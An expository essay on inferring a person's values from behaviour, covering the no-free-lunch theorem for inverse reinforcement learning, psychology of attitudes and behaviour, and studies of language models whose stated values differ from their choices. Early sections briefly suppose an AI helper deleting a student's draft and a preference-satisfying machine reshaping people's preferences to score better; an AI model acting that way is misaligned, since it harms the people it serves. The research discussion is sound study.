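The first four steps depend a little on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Simplicity still doesn't identify the right explanation when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

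Step 5 is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so judging a choice irrational adds information that isn't in the behaviour. But the shortest way to describe everything Ana does may well be to describe what she wants and how she tends to go wrong. In that case, the reasonable explanation would be roughly as simple as the other three.

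Even then, simplicity would not single it out. Any planner and reward function that fit Ana can be converted into another pair by reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back before it starts. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. An observer who relies on simplicity alone therefore can't tell whether Ana wants to be healthy and is fairly good at it, or wants to be ill and is very bad at it.

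### What the theorem leaves untouched

The observer can still predict what Ana does. He knew her policy before he started, so all the explanations give the same predictions for every situation it covers. They differ on what she wants and what she would do if her planner changed. For example, the ordinary explanation implies that she would run more often if a course cured her present bias, while the perfect explanation implies that she had no bias to cure.

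Real observers have seen only a small part of anyone's policy. Ana's friends don't know what she would do if the gym stayed open until ten, and they want to know her values partly so that they can work it out. A reward function that rewards exactly what she does is no use to them, because they would need to know what she would do in that case before they could write the function down. They can therefore reject it as uninformative for prediction without showing that it is false. They can also test different explanations by how well each predicts what she does in new situations.

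Accurately predicting a person's behaviour does not show whether a change in it is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a company that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the sales that they really like the product. A complete policy includes what people do after seeing the advertisements, but two explanations predict the same sales: people got what they wanted, or the company overrode their preferences. A machine designed to satisfy people's inferred preferences might even do better by its own measure by making them easier to satisfy.

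### Adding assumptions about values

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

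Assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want would rule out the perverse explanation, but not the perfect one, on which Ana makes no mistakes. To rule that out, an observer must also assume something about what people value, for example that they mostly care about outcomes like being healthy and not about performing one particular action in each situation. This seems obviously true of people, but the observer couldn't learn it even from a complete record of their behaviour.

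He could also ask Ana. Her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that makes her misreport her values would explain it as well as one that makes her report them honestly. So asking helps only if he assumes that people's sincere reports tend to be right. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such reports are reliable enough, because people describe their values differently when the order of survey questions changes. That seems a better reason to ask several times, in different ways, than not to ask. Declared values are most useful where behaviour is most ambiguous. If Ana says every week that she wants to run and never does, her words are good evidence against the interpretation that she just prefers the sofa.

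Another possibility is to examine the agent's internal decision procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand, whose opponent is betting as though his is stronger. She calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and judge from his confidence that she will lose. Her call fits both explanations, but her decision procedure would distinguish them. This is simple if the procedure is a short program with clearly named variables, but for a human brain, one would first have to find out what its parts represent.

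### Learning the mistakes from data

An observer who is wrong about which mistake a person makes can badly misjudge what that person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine that tried to help based on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

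Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. The theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so they assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tested two additional assumptions. With the first, the observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer what the agent wants in the rest. Rawat and Rust mention a real case like this, a study of professional tennis players. Because the players can safely be assumed to want to win, researchers could infer what they believed about their own serves. With the second, the observer assumes that the agent is close to optimal and adjusts from there.

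The agents were simulated, so Shah and colleagues knew their real values. They moved around grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares, and had various biases, including naive and sophisticated discounting, looking only a few steps ahead, and over- or underconfidence. A neural network served as the planner. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the maximum reward someone could get by acting on the inferred values:

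| What the observer assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 80% |
| The agent's values are known in some tasks | 90% |
| The agent is close to optimal, with a learned bias | 85–86% |
| Nothing about how good the agent is | 3% or less |

The last row shows the result one would expect from the theorem. Without a starting assumption about how well the agent plans, 8,000 examples of its behaviour were almost useless for inferring its values.

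Learning also had a disadvantage, since the neural network was an imprecise planner. For an optimal agent, an exact model recovered 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned models recovered about 86–87%. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce this loss. The assumption that an agent has the same bias in every task will probably be harder to justify outside a simulation. Ana, for example, may badly misjudge how long a report will take but accurately estimate how long dinner will take to cook.

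### Goals behind failed plans

Some mistakes happen because planning is difficult, and an observer can model this directly. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the agent as searching for a plan until a limited search budget runs out, carrying out the best partial plan, and then searching again. The budget varies randomly. The observer simulates this kind of planning for each goal the agent might have and keeps the goals whose simulated plans match what the agent does.

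In one of their mazes, each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can now never reach the gem. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because the agent walked past the door to the red one and opened a door on the way to the blue one. An observer who judged the agent only by what it achieved would have no reason to think it wanted the blue gem.

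Over ten such episodes, the program's inferences correlated at 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.51 for a method based on noisy choice. The noisy-choice method did worse partly because it treats turning back as a fairly likely random slip, whereas people take it as a sign that the agent had a different goal. Only eight people took part in this comparison, so the exact figures are not very reliable. In a separate test, the program inferred the goals of five people as they solved the puzzles. Three-quarters of the way through, it identified the right goal 79% of the time when there were three possible goals, and 73% when there were five.

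However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program chose from a short list of goals that did not include wanting to lose, and they acknowledge that the goals people pursue are practically endless. The program needs the same kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs. It shows how much an observer can infer from a failure after making that assumption.

### When mistakes are informative

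Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an agent's mistakes can make its values easier to infer, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes to expect. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into another lane. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in the same way whether or not she likes going fast, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she does. A driver who looks only a few steps ahead merges normally if she doesn't care much about speed, but tries to overtake by going off the road if she does.

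A driver in the simulation could have any of four sets of values. Watching the driver who looked furthest ahead gave the observer almost no information about which set she had, while watching the one who looked least far ahead narrowed the possibilities to about two. In simpler simulated worlds, Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality, and all except a distorted view of gains and losses could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did.

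Random slips can also be informative. If Ana always picked the option she valued more, her choosing a run over the sofa would show only that she prefers the run. If she slips more often when she values the options almost equally, how often she slips also shows how strong her preference is.

These benefits depend on knowing what kind of mistake the agent makes. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that a biased agent was noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, it could underestimate the value of a large reward that a short-sighted agent had overlooked. But the observer often needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. Even confusing steep discounting with a short planning horizon was better than assuming noisy rationality, at least in the cases the researchers tried.

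All these agents were simulated, and each had a single bias. Chan and colleagues chose simulation because nobody has an independent record of real people's values to check the inferences against. This is a serious obstacle for the whole field, and it means nobody knows how well the methods would work on someone like Ana, who might be forgetful, present-biased and overoptimistic on the same evening.

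### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate (2024) think in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, since a complete one would have to answer most of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It therefore matters whether the values inferred from a nearly correct model are also nearly correct.

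In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred values. But they also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people would steadily produce better inferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a later mathematical analysis, is more pessimistic. It concludes that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

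The two results are compatible, because Hong and Bhatia's guarantee holds only under the conditions they assume. The practical question is how often real mistakes resemble their harmful examples, which they designed to mislead. Ordinary biases like Ana's present bias aren't designed that way, but they can still badly mislead an observer near a threshold. If her β were 0.84, she would see a small gain in filling in the form, and at 0.82 a small loss. An observer who assumed that she had no present bias would conclude that the form is worth filling in in the first case but not in the second, although it is worth 2 to her in both.

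Since the type of mistake seems to matter more than its exact size, Ana's friends could start by finding out which type she makes. They could send her a reminder one Thursday and offer to finish her report the next Thursday. If she runs after the reminder, she had probably forgotten before, and her earlier evenings at home are weak evidence that she prefers the sofa. If she stays home both times, they still can't be sure she prefers it, but fewer other explanations remain.

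## How well values predict what an agent will do

Suppose Ana's friends know that she values her health. They still have to work out how likely she is to run on Thursday. Psychologists have studied predictions like this since the 1930s, mostly starting from attitudes, such as a favourable view of a church. Attitudes are narrower than values, but in both cases an observer has to infer what someone will do from what she thinks.

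### Early doubts about attitudes

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, but only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 92% of those that replied said no.

The study has serious flaws, some of which Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) discuss in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. The letter also asked what the establishment would do, so it measured an intention rather than an attitude. And because almost everyone served the couple, behaviour hardly varied, which left little for the replies to predict.

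Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that people commonly misread LaPiere. They say he found a gap between people's real tendencies to act and their answers to a questionnaire. This fits LaPiere's complaint, which Sechrest (2010) quotes in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

Studies with better designs also found that attitudes predicted behaviour poorly. In 1937, Stephen Corey asked students what they thought of cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their answers had almost no correlation with how much they cheated. In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed the research and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide what they do.

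It is easier to see how weak a correlation of 0.30 is by converting it into accuracy. Suppose an observer predicts that everyone whose attitude is above the median will also be above the median in behaviour, and that everyone else will be below it. If attitude and behaviour jointly follow a normal distribution (the two-variable bell curve), the share of people he places correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

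where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

| Correlation | Share of people on the predicted side of the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.13 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.53 | 68% |
| 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

At Wicker's upper limit, the observer's predictions are only 10 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. At 0.53, the average correlation Sheeran found between intentions and behaviour, the observer is still wrong about nearly a third of people.

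The formula suits behaviour that comes in degrees, such as how often people run, but it can mislead when nearly everyone does the same thing. Someone who predicted that every hotel and restaurant would serve LaPiere's companions would have been right more than 99% of the time without knowing anyone's attitude.

### Matching the attitude to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied to Wicker that researchers had been comparing attitudes with acts that didn't match them. An act has a target, an action, a context and a time. In one of their examples, someone enrols (action) in a continuing education course (target) at a local college (context) the next time it is offered (time). An attitude should predict the act well if it concerns the same four things. Ana's view of health in general doesn't specify most of them, so it should be a poor predictor of whether she runs in the park on Thursday.

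The evidence supports this. Ajzen and colleagues cite Kraus's meta-analysis of eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude matched the act. Attitudes towards the act itself correlated with behaviour at 0.54, and general attitudes at only 0.13. By the formula, these correlations correspond to placing 68% and 54% of people correctly.

The closer a question gets to a specific act, the less it is about values. If Ana's friends ask how she feels about running in the park on Thursday, her answer already takes account of the weather, her deadline and how tired she expects to be. If her answer correctly predicts whether she runs, that shows that people often do what they favour doing, but not that someone who knew only her values could have made the same prediction.

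Ajzen and Fishbein's other suggestion, to look at many behaviours together, is more useful to someone who knows only general attitudes or values. People can express the same attitude in different ways. Of two people equally fond of their church, one may give it money and the other time, so neither act alone is a good measure of their fondness. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. The attitudes typically predicted single behaviours poorly, but their correlations with the total were between 0.61 and 0.71.

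A sum is easier to predict because the reasons that affect only one act tend to cancel out. If each of *n* acts correlates at *r* with the attitude, and any two acts correlate at *c* with each other, the total correlates with the attitude at

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

With *r* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.09, this gives 0.47 for ten acts and 0.64 for a hundred. So Ana's friends could predict fairly well whether she does more for her health over a year than most people do, but still predict poorly what she will do on Thursday.

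Attitudes also predict single acts better for some people than for others. In 1982, Sivacek and Crano studied students whose university was considering a compulsory final exam. The correlations between attitudes to the exam and acts such as signing a petition against it were 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students with the least at stake, and 0.60 to 0.74 among the third with the most. Experience matters too. How much students liked various puzzles was a much better guide to which ones they later chose if they had tried the puzzles than if they had only seen them solved.

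A meta-analysis of 466 results, by Wallace and others, found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when the behaviour is difficult or people face social pressure. Ana's attitude to exercise should therefore better predict whether she takes the stairs than whether she finishes a marathon, which also requires time, training and healthy knees.

### Personal values and behaviour

Values are even broader than most attitudes, so they should predict single acts weakly. The large body of research on helping and harming others shows a clear pattern. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) uses four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. People who focus more on others, for example in their values, generally score higher on outcomes such as helping and volunteering, and lower on outcomes such as theft and violence.

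This doesn't show how accurately values predict what one person will do. In a sample of 176,216, even a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant, though it would place only 50.3% of people on the correct side of the median. Some of the outcomes were attitudes rather than actions, so part of the result relates self-reports to other self-reports.

When researchers report the size of the link between values and behaviour, it tends to be modest. Across 305 studies of what protects young people from antisocial behaviour, prosocial values were among the strongest factors, with a correlation slightly stronger than −0.20. If people were split into a more antisocial half and a less antisocial half, predicting from a correlation of that size would put about 56% of them in the correct half. This could still matter a great deal to a government trying to reduce crime nationally, but it gives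 a teacher little reason to trust or suspect any particular pupil.

*Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of values and behaviour, finds differences as well as similarities between the motives for helping and for harming. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that someone who cares little about helping is likely to do harm.

Self-reports are a common weakness in this research, because someone who likes to think of himself as kind may exaggerate both his values and his good deeds. *Linking self-transcendence values to classroom prosocial behavior* (2025) avoids this by having teachers rate the behaviour. Among 395 pupils, those who cared more about others in fourth grade became more helpful in fifth grade. The pupils' sense that their teachers supported their autonomy mediated this link, so the same values might predict less in a classroom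 where pupils feel they have no say.

### Hypothetical dilemmas and real shocks

Another way to test the inference is to ask people what would be right in an imagined situation and then put them in a real one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) did this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* with a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person.

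Students first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several in ten imagined dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine. They were told that five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. No mouse was shocked. Another 83 students only imagined the situation.

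Of the students who faced real mice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who imagined it. In the imagined version, each extra point of support for sacrificing one to save several (on a five-point scale) multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14. In the real version, it multiplied them by 1.35, which was not statistically different from no effect. However, students who approved more of such sacrifices had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

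The study drew four published criticisms. In *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior* (2019), Evans and Brandt pointed out that one link can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two don't differ significantly. They tested the difference between the study's two links and found that it was not significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accepted this but said that the study had too few participants for that test. They maintained that the real-life group was large enough to detect a link as strong as the one in the imagined version. This is hard to accept, because their figures for the real-life group imply a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14, the odds ratio in the imagined version.

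Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings of both options into one score and found a marginally significant link with the real choice. Bostyn and Roets replied that this score discards information and relies on assumptions that the data contradict. Plunkett and Greene also argued that researchers use trolley problems mainly to study how people think, not how they differ from one another. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) similarly defended hypothetical dilemmas on the grounds that few people ever face such a choice but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed.

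Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) objected that the study had not answered the question it was designed to answer, and that people may treat harm to mice differently from harm to people. Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected a weak link for much the same reason, since the dilemmas and the real choice had different targets, actions and contexts. No participant judged the choice about the mice in advance and then faced it for real.

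A later project comes closer to a fair test. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose between letting two people receive real, painful shocks and having a third person shocked instead. Their earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did. Bostyn, who worked on the project, calls the link "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

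Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, also found a link between hypothetical and real choices, even though 301 participants had answered the hypothetical questions four to five years earlier. In the real dilemma, the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the hypothetical dilemmas were more likely to minimise losses, and those who had failed to prevent the greater harm were more likely to fail again. The evidence was weaker for people who had actively made things worse.

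Together, these studies suggest that hypothetical answers weakly predict real choices. The original study probably found no link partly because its sample was too small to reliably detect a modest one.

### Predicting one's own generosity

Ana's friends could also just ask her what she will do. She knows more about her values than they do, but people are not very good at this kind of forecast, particularly when the act would reflect well on them. Dunning (2013) describes in *The paradox of knowing* how he and Nicholas Epley compared students' predictions about themselves with their predictions about others and with what people did:

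| Act | Predicted for self | Predicted for others | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The students were fairly realistic about other people but expected better of themselves. In another of these experiments, many students predicted that they would take on an unpleasant task rather than give it to someone else, especially if the other person was a ten-year-old girl. ScienceBlog (2001) reports that most students who faced the real decision took the easier job, and that it made no difference whether the other person was the girl or a fellow student.

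Leaving aside whether people overestimate themselves, students' predictions about themselves in one of the voting studies distinguished voters from non-voters about as well as predictions by strangers who knew five facts about them. The students' predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.51, and the strangers' predictions at 0.48.

Dunning thinks people mispredict their own behaviour because they rely on their intentions and ignore their circumstances. Students said they would be about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether they were alone or in a group. They expected being in a group to reduce other people's helping from 72% to 50%, but the actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. The same mistake can lead people to turn down useful help. Participants thought a service that monitored their spending would make almost no difference to whether they kept to their budgets,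 but it made them about 11% more likely to succeed. Reminders are therefore probably worth sending even to people who say they don't need them.

People in some cultures predict their own generosity more accurately than people in others. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away many fewer sweets than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted.

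### What each explanation predicts for Ana

How Ana would respond to help depends on why she has not been exercising, so knowing what she values or what she says she will do isn't enough to predict it. The table gives the most likely effect of four offers of help under each of the six explanations.

| Why Ana doesn't exercise | Reminder | Commitment contract | Nearer gym | Lighter workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
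| Her work matters more | No effect | She has little reason to sign | Helps if the shorter trip tips the balance | Helps a lot |
| Present bias | Little effect, since she puts it off again | Helps if she signs and the penalty is big enough | Helps, because the immediate effort is smaller | Helps only if work makes exercise feel harder |
| Akrasia | Little effect, since she already knows what she thinks best | May help, by making the sofa less attractive | May help, by giving her less to resist | Helps only if tiredness adds to the temptation |
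| The gym closes before she gets there | No effect, unless it prompts a new plan | She may sign and lose her money | Helps if she can arrive before it closes | Helps if she leaves work earlier |
| She forgets | Helps a lot | Helps only if the penalty keeps it on her mind | Helps if she walks past it | Helps if she forgets because she is busy |
| She doesn't value her health | No effect | She refuses, or signs for some other reason | No effect | She does something else with the time |

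No single offer distinguishes all six explanations. A lighter workload could help in five of the rows, so if Ana starts exercising when her deadline passes, her friends have mostly ruled out only the last one. A reminder is more informative. Suppose her friends think forgetting and present bias are equally likely, and expect a reminder to get her running 70% of the time if she forgets but 20% of the time if she is present-biased. If she runs after a reminder, the probability that she had been forgetting rises from 50% to 78% (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2)).

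### Biases and scatter

Some failures to act on values push behaviour in a predictable direction. Present bias makes people do less of what is unpleasant now but good for them later, and more of what is pleasant now but bad for them later. The planning fallacy makes them underestimate how long tasks will take, so they finish late. People who forget a plan do whatever they would have done without it, such as spending the evening at home. People also overestimate how generous they will be, and usually how much effort they will make.

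An observer who knows roughly how large a bias is can correct for it. If 83% of a new group of students say they will buy a daffodil, he should expect closer to 43% to buy one. The correction works better for groups than for individuals, since he still can't tell which students will back out.

Other failures mainly add random variation. If Ana's values leave two jobs unranked, she could take either. Moods, interruptions and careless choices can also shift her actions in either direction, and her friends can't predict what she'll do on a particular evening just by knowing that these things happen. But her friends can average over many evenings, which is why the total of many acts is easier to predict than a single one.

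Random errors in behaviour can bias estimates of a person's values. When someone has a strong preference, errors can only move her away from it, so they make people look less committed to what they value most.

Akrasia is harder to classify. It usually favours whatever is close and pleasant, but Huckleberry Finn acted against his better judgment out of loyalty when he did not turn in his friend. An observer who always expected akrasia to make people behave worse would have mispredicted what he did.

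### Multiplying the steps

Ana's friends could try to estimate her chance of running on Thursday step by step. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that her values favour a run that day. If they do, there is an 85% chance that she still thinks so when the time comes. If she does, there is an 80% chance that she decides to go, and if she decides to go, a 75% chance that she has a workable plan and carries it out. The chance that she gets all the way is

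0.8 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.41

Every step is likely, but she will probably stay at home. Her actual chance of running is slightly higher, because she might also run for some other reason, such as a friend ringing the bell.

The multiplication is correct if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have. The result can be wrong if her friends use overall averages, because the steps often depend on the same things. Suppose half of Ana's weeks are calm, and each step then succeeds 95% of the time. In busy weeks the steps succeed 65%, 75%, 65% and 55% of the time. The averages are still 80%, 85%, 80% and 75%, but she completes all four steps in 81% of calm weeks and 17% of busy ones, or 49% overall.

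Dependence between the steps can also lower Ana's chance of going for a run. She may most often judge a run best after a long day at her desk, which is also when she is most likely to leave too late. Multiplying the average probabilities would then overestimate her chance.

### Values and past behaviour

Her friends could instead count how often she has run. If she ran on one of the last ten Thursdays, a simple forecast for the next is about 10%. This has a big advantage over starting from her values, because her record already reflects her forgetting, present bias and bad plans, even if nobody knows which of them kept her from running.

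People seem to judge how well goals predict actions more accurately for others than for themselves. When predicting exam results, they rely on past performance for other people but give too much weight to their own target score for themselves. Dunning also cites studies in which people who knew someone well predicted that person's behaviour better than the person did. For example, roommates and parents of students were better than the students at predicting how long the students' relationships would last.

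Past behaviour is a poor guide when the situation has changed, and sometimes the person's own earlier action is what changed it. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants watched the shocks being given and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn says that knowing the first choice didn't help predict the second. This can be true even though two-thirds didn't switch. If 79% chose the more popular option each time and the two choices were unrelated, about a third would switch by chance (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33). Someone who knew that a participant cared a lot about fairness might have predicted the second choice better than someone who had only watched the first.

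Ana's values also matter for predicting whether she would exercise more if a gym opened next to her office. Her record over ten Thursdays puts her chance of exercising at 10%, while the step-by-step estimate was 41%, so at least one of the four figures in that estimate must have been too high. The record doesn't show which one. If she rarely has a workable plan, that step must succeed only about 18% of the time (0.10 / 0.544), and a gym that raised it to 75% would bring her chance up to 41%. If instead her values seldom favour exercise, the gym would leave her chance at about 10%.

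## What language models say they value and what they do

Ana's friends can compare what she says with what she does, and researchers have started to do the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They often measure a model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The answers help predict its behaviour only if they match what it does in particular situations.

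An early study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), compared two models' answers to a questionnaire about abstract moral values with their judgments of concrete moral violations. Each model's answers were reasonably consistent within either test but contradicted each other between the two. Both tests measured judgments, so neither showed what a model would do.

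### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, came closer to testing action. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, to make 132 settings, and took 56 values from Schwartz's theory. For each value in each setting, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. Seven models then rated how far they agreed with each value in each setting and, in a separate task, picked one of the two actions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, disagreed with "social power" in the context of health in Nigeria, then picked the action that expressed it.

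The models' stated values and chosen actions conflicted in only 14–19% of cases. On the main measure, the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o-mini averaged just 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.18. But F1 ignores every case in which a model endorsed a value and also picked the action that expressed it, and those were the majority. The conflict rate is better than chance, though by less than it seems, because Shen and colleagues report that 70–80% of the answers favoured the value. If 75% did in both tasks, unrelated answers would conflict 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25).

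The models also differed in which kind of mismatch was more common. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value but picked the action against it 903 times, and did the reverse 203 times. Of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 mismatches, 1,385 were the reverse. Correcting for the gap would therefore require a different adjustment for each model.

Some of the mismatches may come from flaws in the test. One model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, then picked an action that involved publicly criticising members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. This counted as a mismatch, although many loyal people do the same. When 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of the actions, they judged 88% correct, so perhaps one action in eight does not express the value it is labelled with. That share is nearly as large as the share of mismatches, although the mislabelled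 actions need not be the ones that produced the mismatches.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took more realistic situations from 3,000 Reddit posts by people asking for advice. They used two models to help write 15,000 questions about these situations. Each question offered four actions, which expressed four different values out of Schwartz's ten. Ten models and 47 people answered these questions and a standard value questionnaire, though each person saw only a small sample of the situations. Huang and colleagues compared each value's importance in the questionnaire with how often respondents chose the matching actions. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

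These figures resemble the modest correlations between people's values and their behaviour, but they measure something else. Most of the human research tests whether people who value helping more than others do also help more than others. Huang and colleagues' figures show whether the values that score highest in the questionnaire are also the ones chosen most often in the situations. The figures are very uncertain because they compare only ten values. If each value counts as one independent observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 for the models and from −0.3 to 0.8 for the people. Testing ten models adds little information, because any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more. So the study gives no good reason to think that models are less consistent than people.

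The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average choices of the 47 people, although individual people differed widely. One possible reason is that some options are better advice than others. In one post, a parent is upset that an ex-partner will take their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. The options include reminding the ex of the family's traditions and proposing a meeting to clarify what they had agreed. Someone who cares deeply about tradition could still propose the meeting because it seems more likely to work, so her choice would reveal little about how much she values tradition.

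### Changing what a model says

A correlation between a model's stated values and its choices can't show whether the values influence the choices. Webb and Sheeran addressed this problem in people by reviewing experiments that changed participants' intentions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* by retraining models.

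The Words and Deeds Consistency Test consists of 1,225 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asks directly about an opinion, a value or a piece of textbook economics, and the other describes a situation in which it matters. In one pair, the first question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the second asks the model to choose, as a counsellor at a summer camp, between an individual obstacle race and a team challenge. Each question has two options, so random answers would match half the time. The 12 models tested gave matching answers on 49% to 76% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, which is what a model would get if it answered consistently on 52% of the pairs and at random on the rest.

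Xu and colleagues then trained four models to reverse their answers to the direct questions about opinions and values. The direct answers changed much more than the choices in the matching situations, and many of the choices that did change moved the wrong way. Training the choices had a similarly weak and erratic effect on the direct answers. A company that trains a model to state better values therefore can't assume that the model will act on them.

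Xu and colleagues suspect that models draw on separate knowledge for the two kinds of question. But a model trained on reversed answers may only learn to answer those particular questions differently, without learning a principle it could apply elsewhere. Consistency improved when the researchers broadened the training with newly generated pairs of questions and situations. One model reached 0.86, compared with 0.71 when they just repeated the original questions, while another only went from 0.53 to 0.63.

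They also conclude that the extra training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot makes the inconsistency worse. Their own numbers give only partial support:

| Model | Share of matching answers, before and after | Similarity of probabilities, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.63, 0.66 | 0.97, 0.73 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 0.65, 0.54 | 0.83, 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.96, 0.56 |
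| Llama 3 8B | 0.61, 0.64 | 0.97, 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.96, 0.81 |

The share of matching answers rose in three of the five models. Only the second measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the two options, fell in all five. It would fall even if the training only made models more decisive. Suppose that before training, a model gives option A a probability of 51% in the direct question and 49% in the situation. The answers differ, but the similarity is almost 1. If the probabilities after training are 95% and 5%, the answers still differ, but the similarity drops to about 0.29.

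### Knowing the right answer and giving another

Other studies concern a gap between what a model knows and what it does, in which its values play little part. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested language models on noughts and crosses and on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. A good player tries every option often enough to learn which is best. Language models tend to settle too early on whichever has given the highest reward so far, even when they know enough to do better. Schmied and colleagues call this failure to act on knowledge the "knowing-doing gap".

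They narrowed the gap by having the models write out their reasoning before each choice and rewarding them based on the results. This training also made the models explore more. The improvement suggests that the models lacked a skill they could learn through practice. Their problem looks more like a failure to carry out a plan than like Ana's problem, since she stays on the sofa even though she knows how to go for a run.

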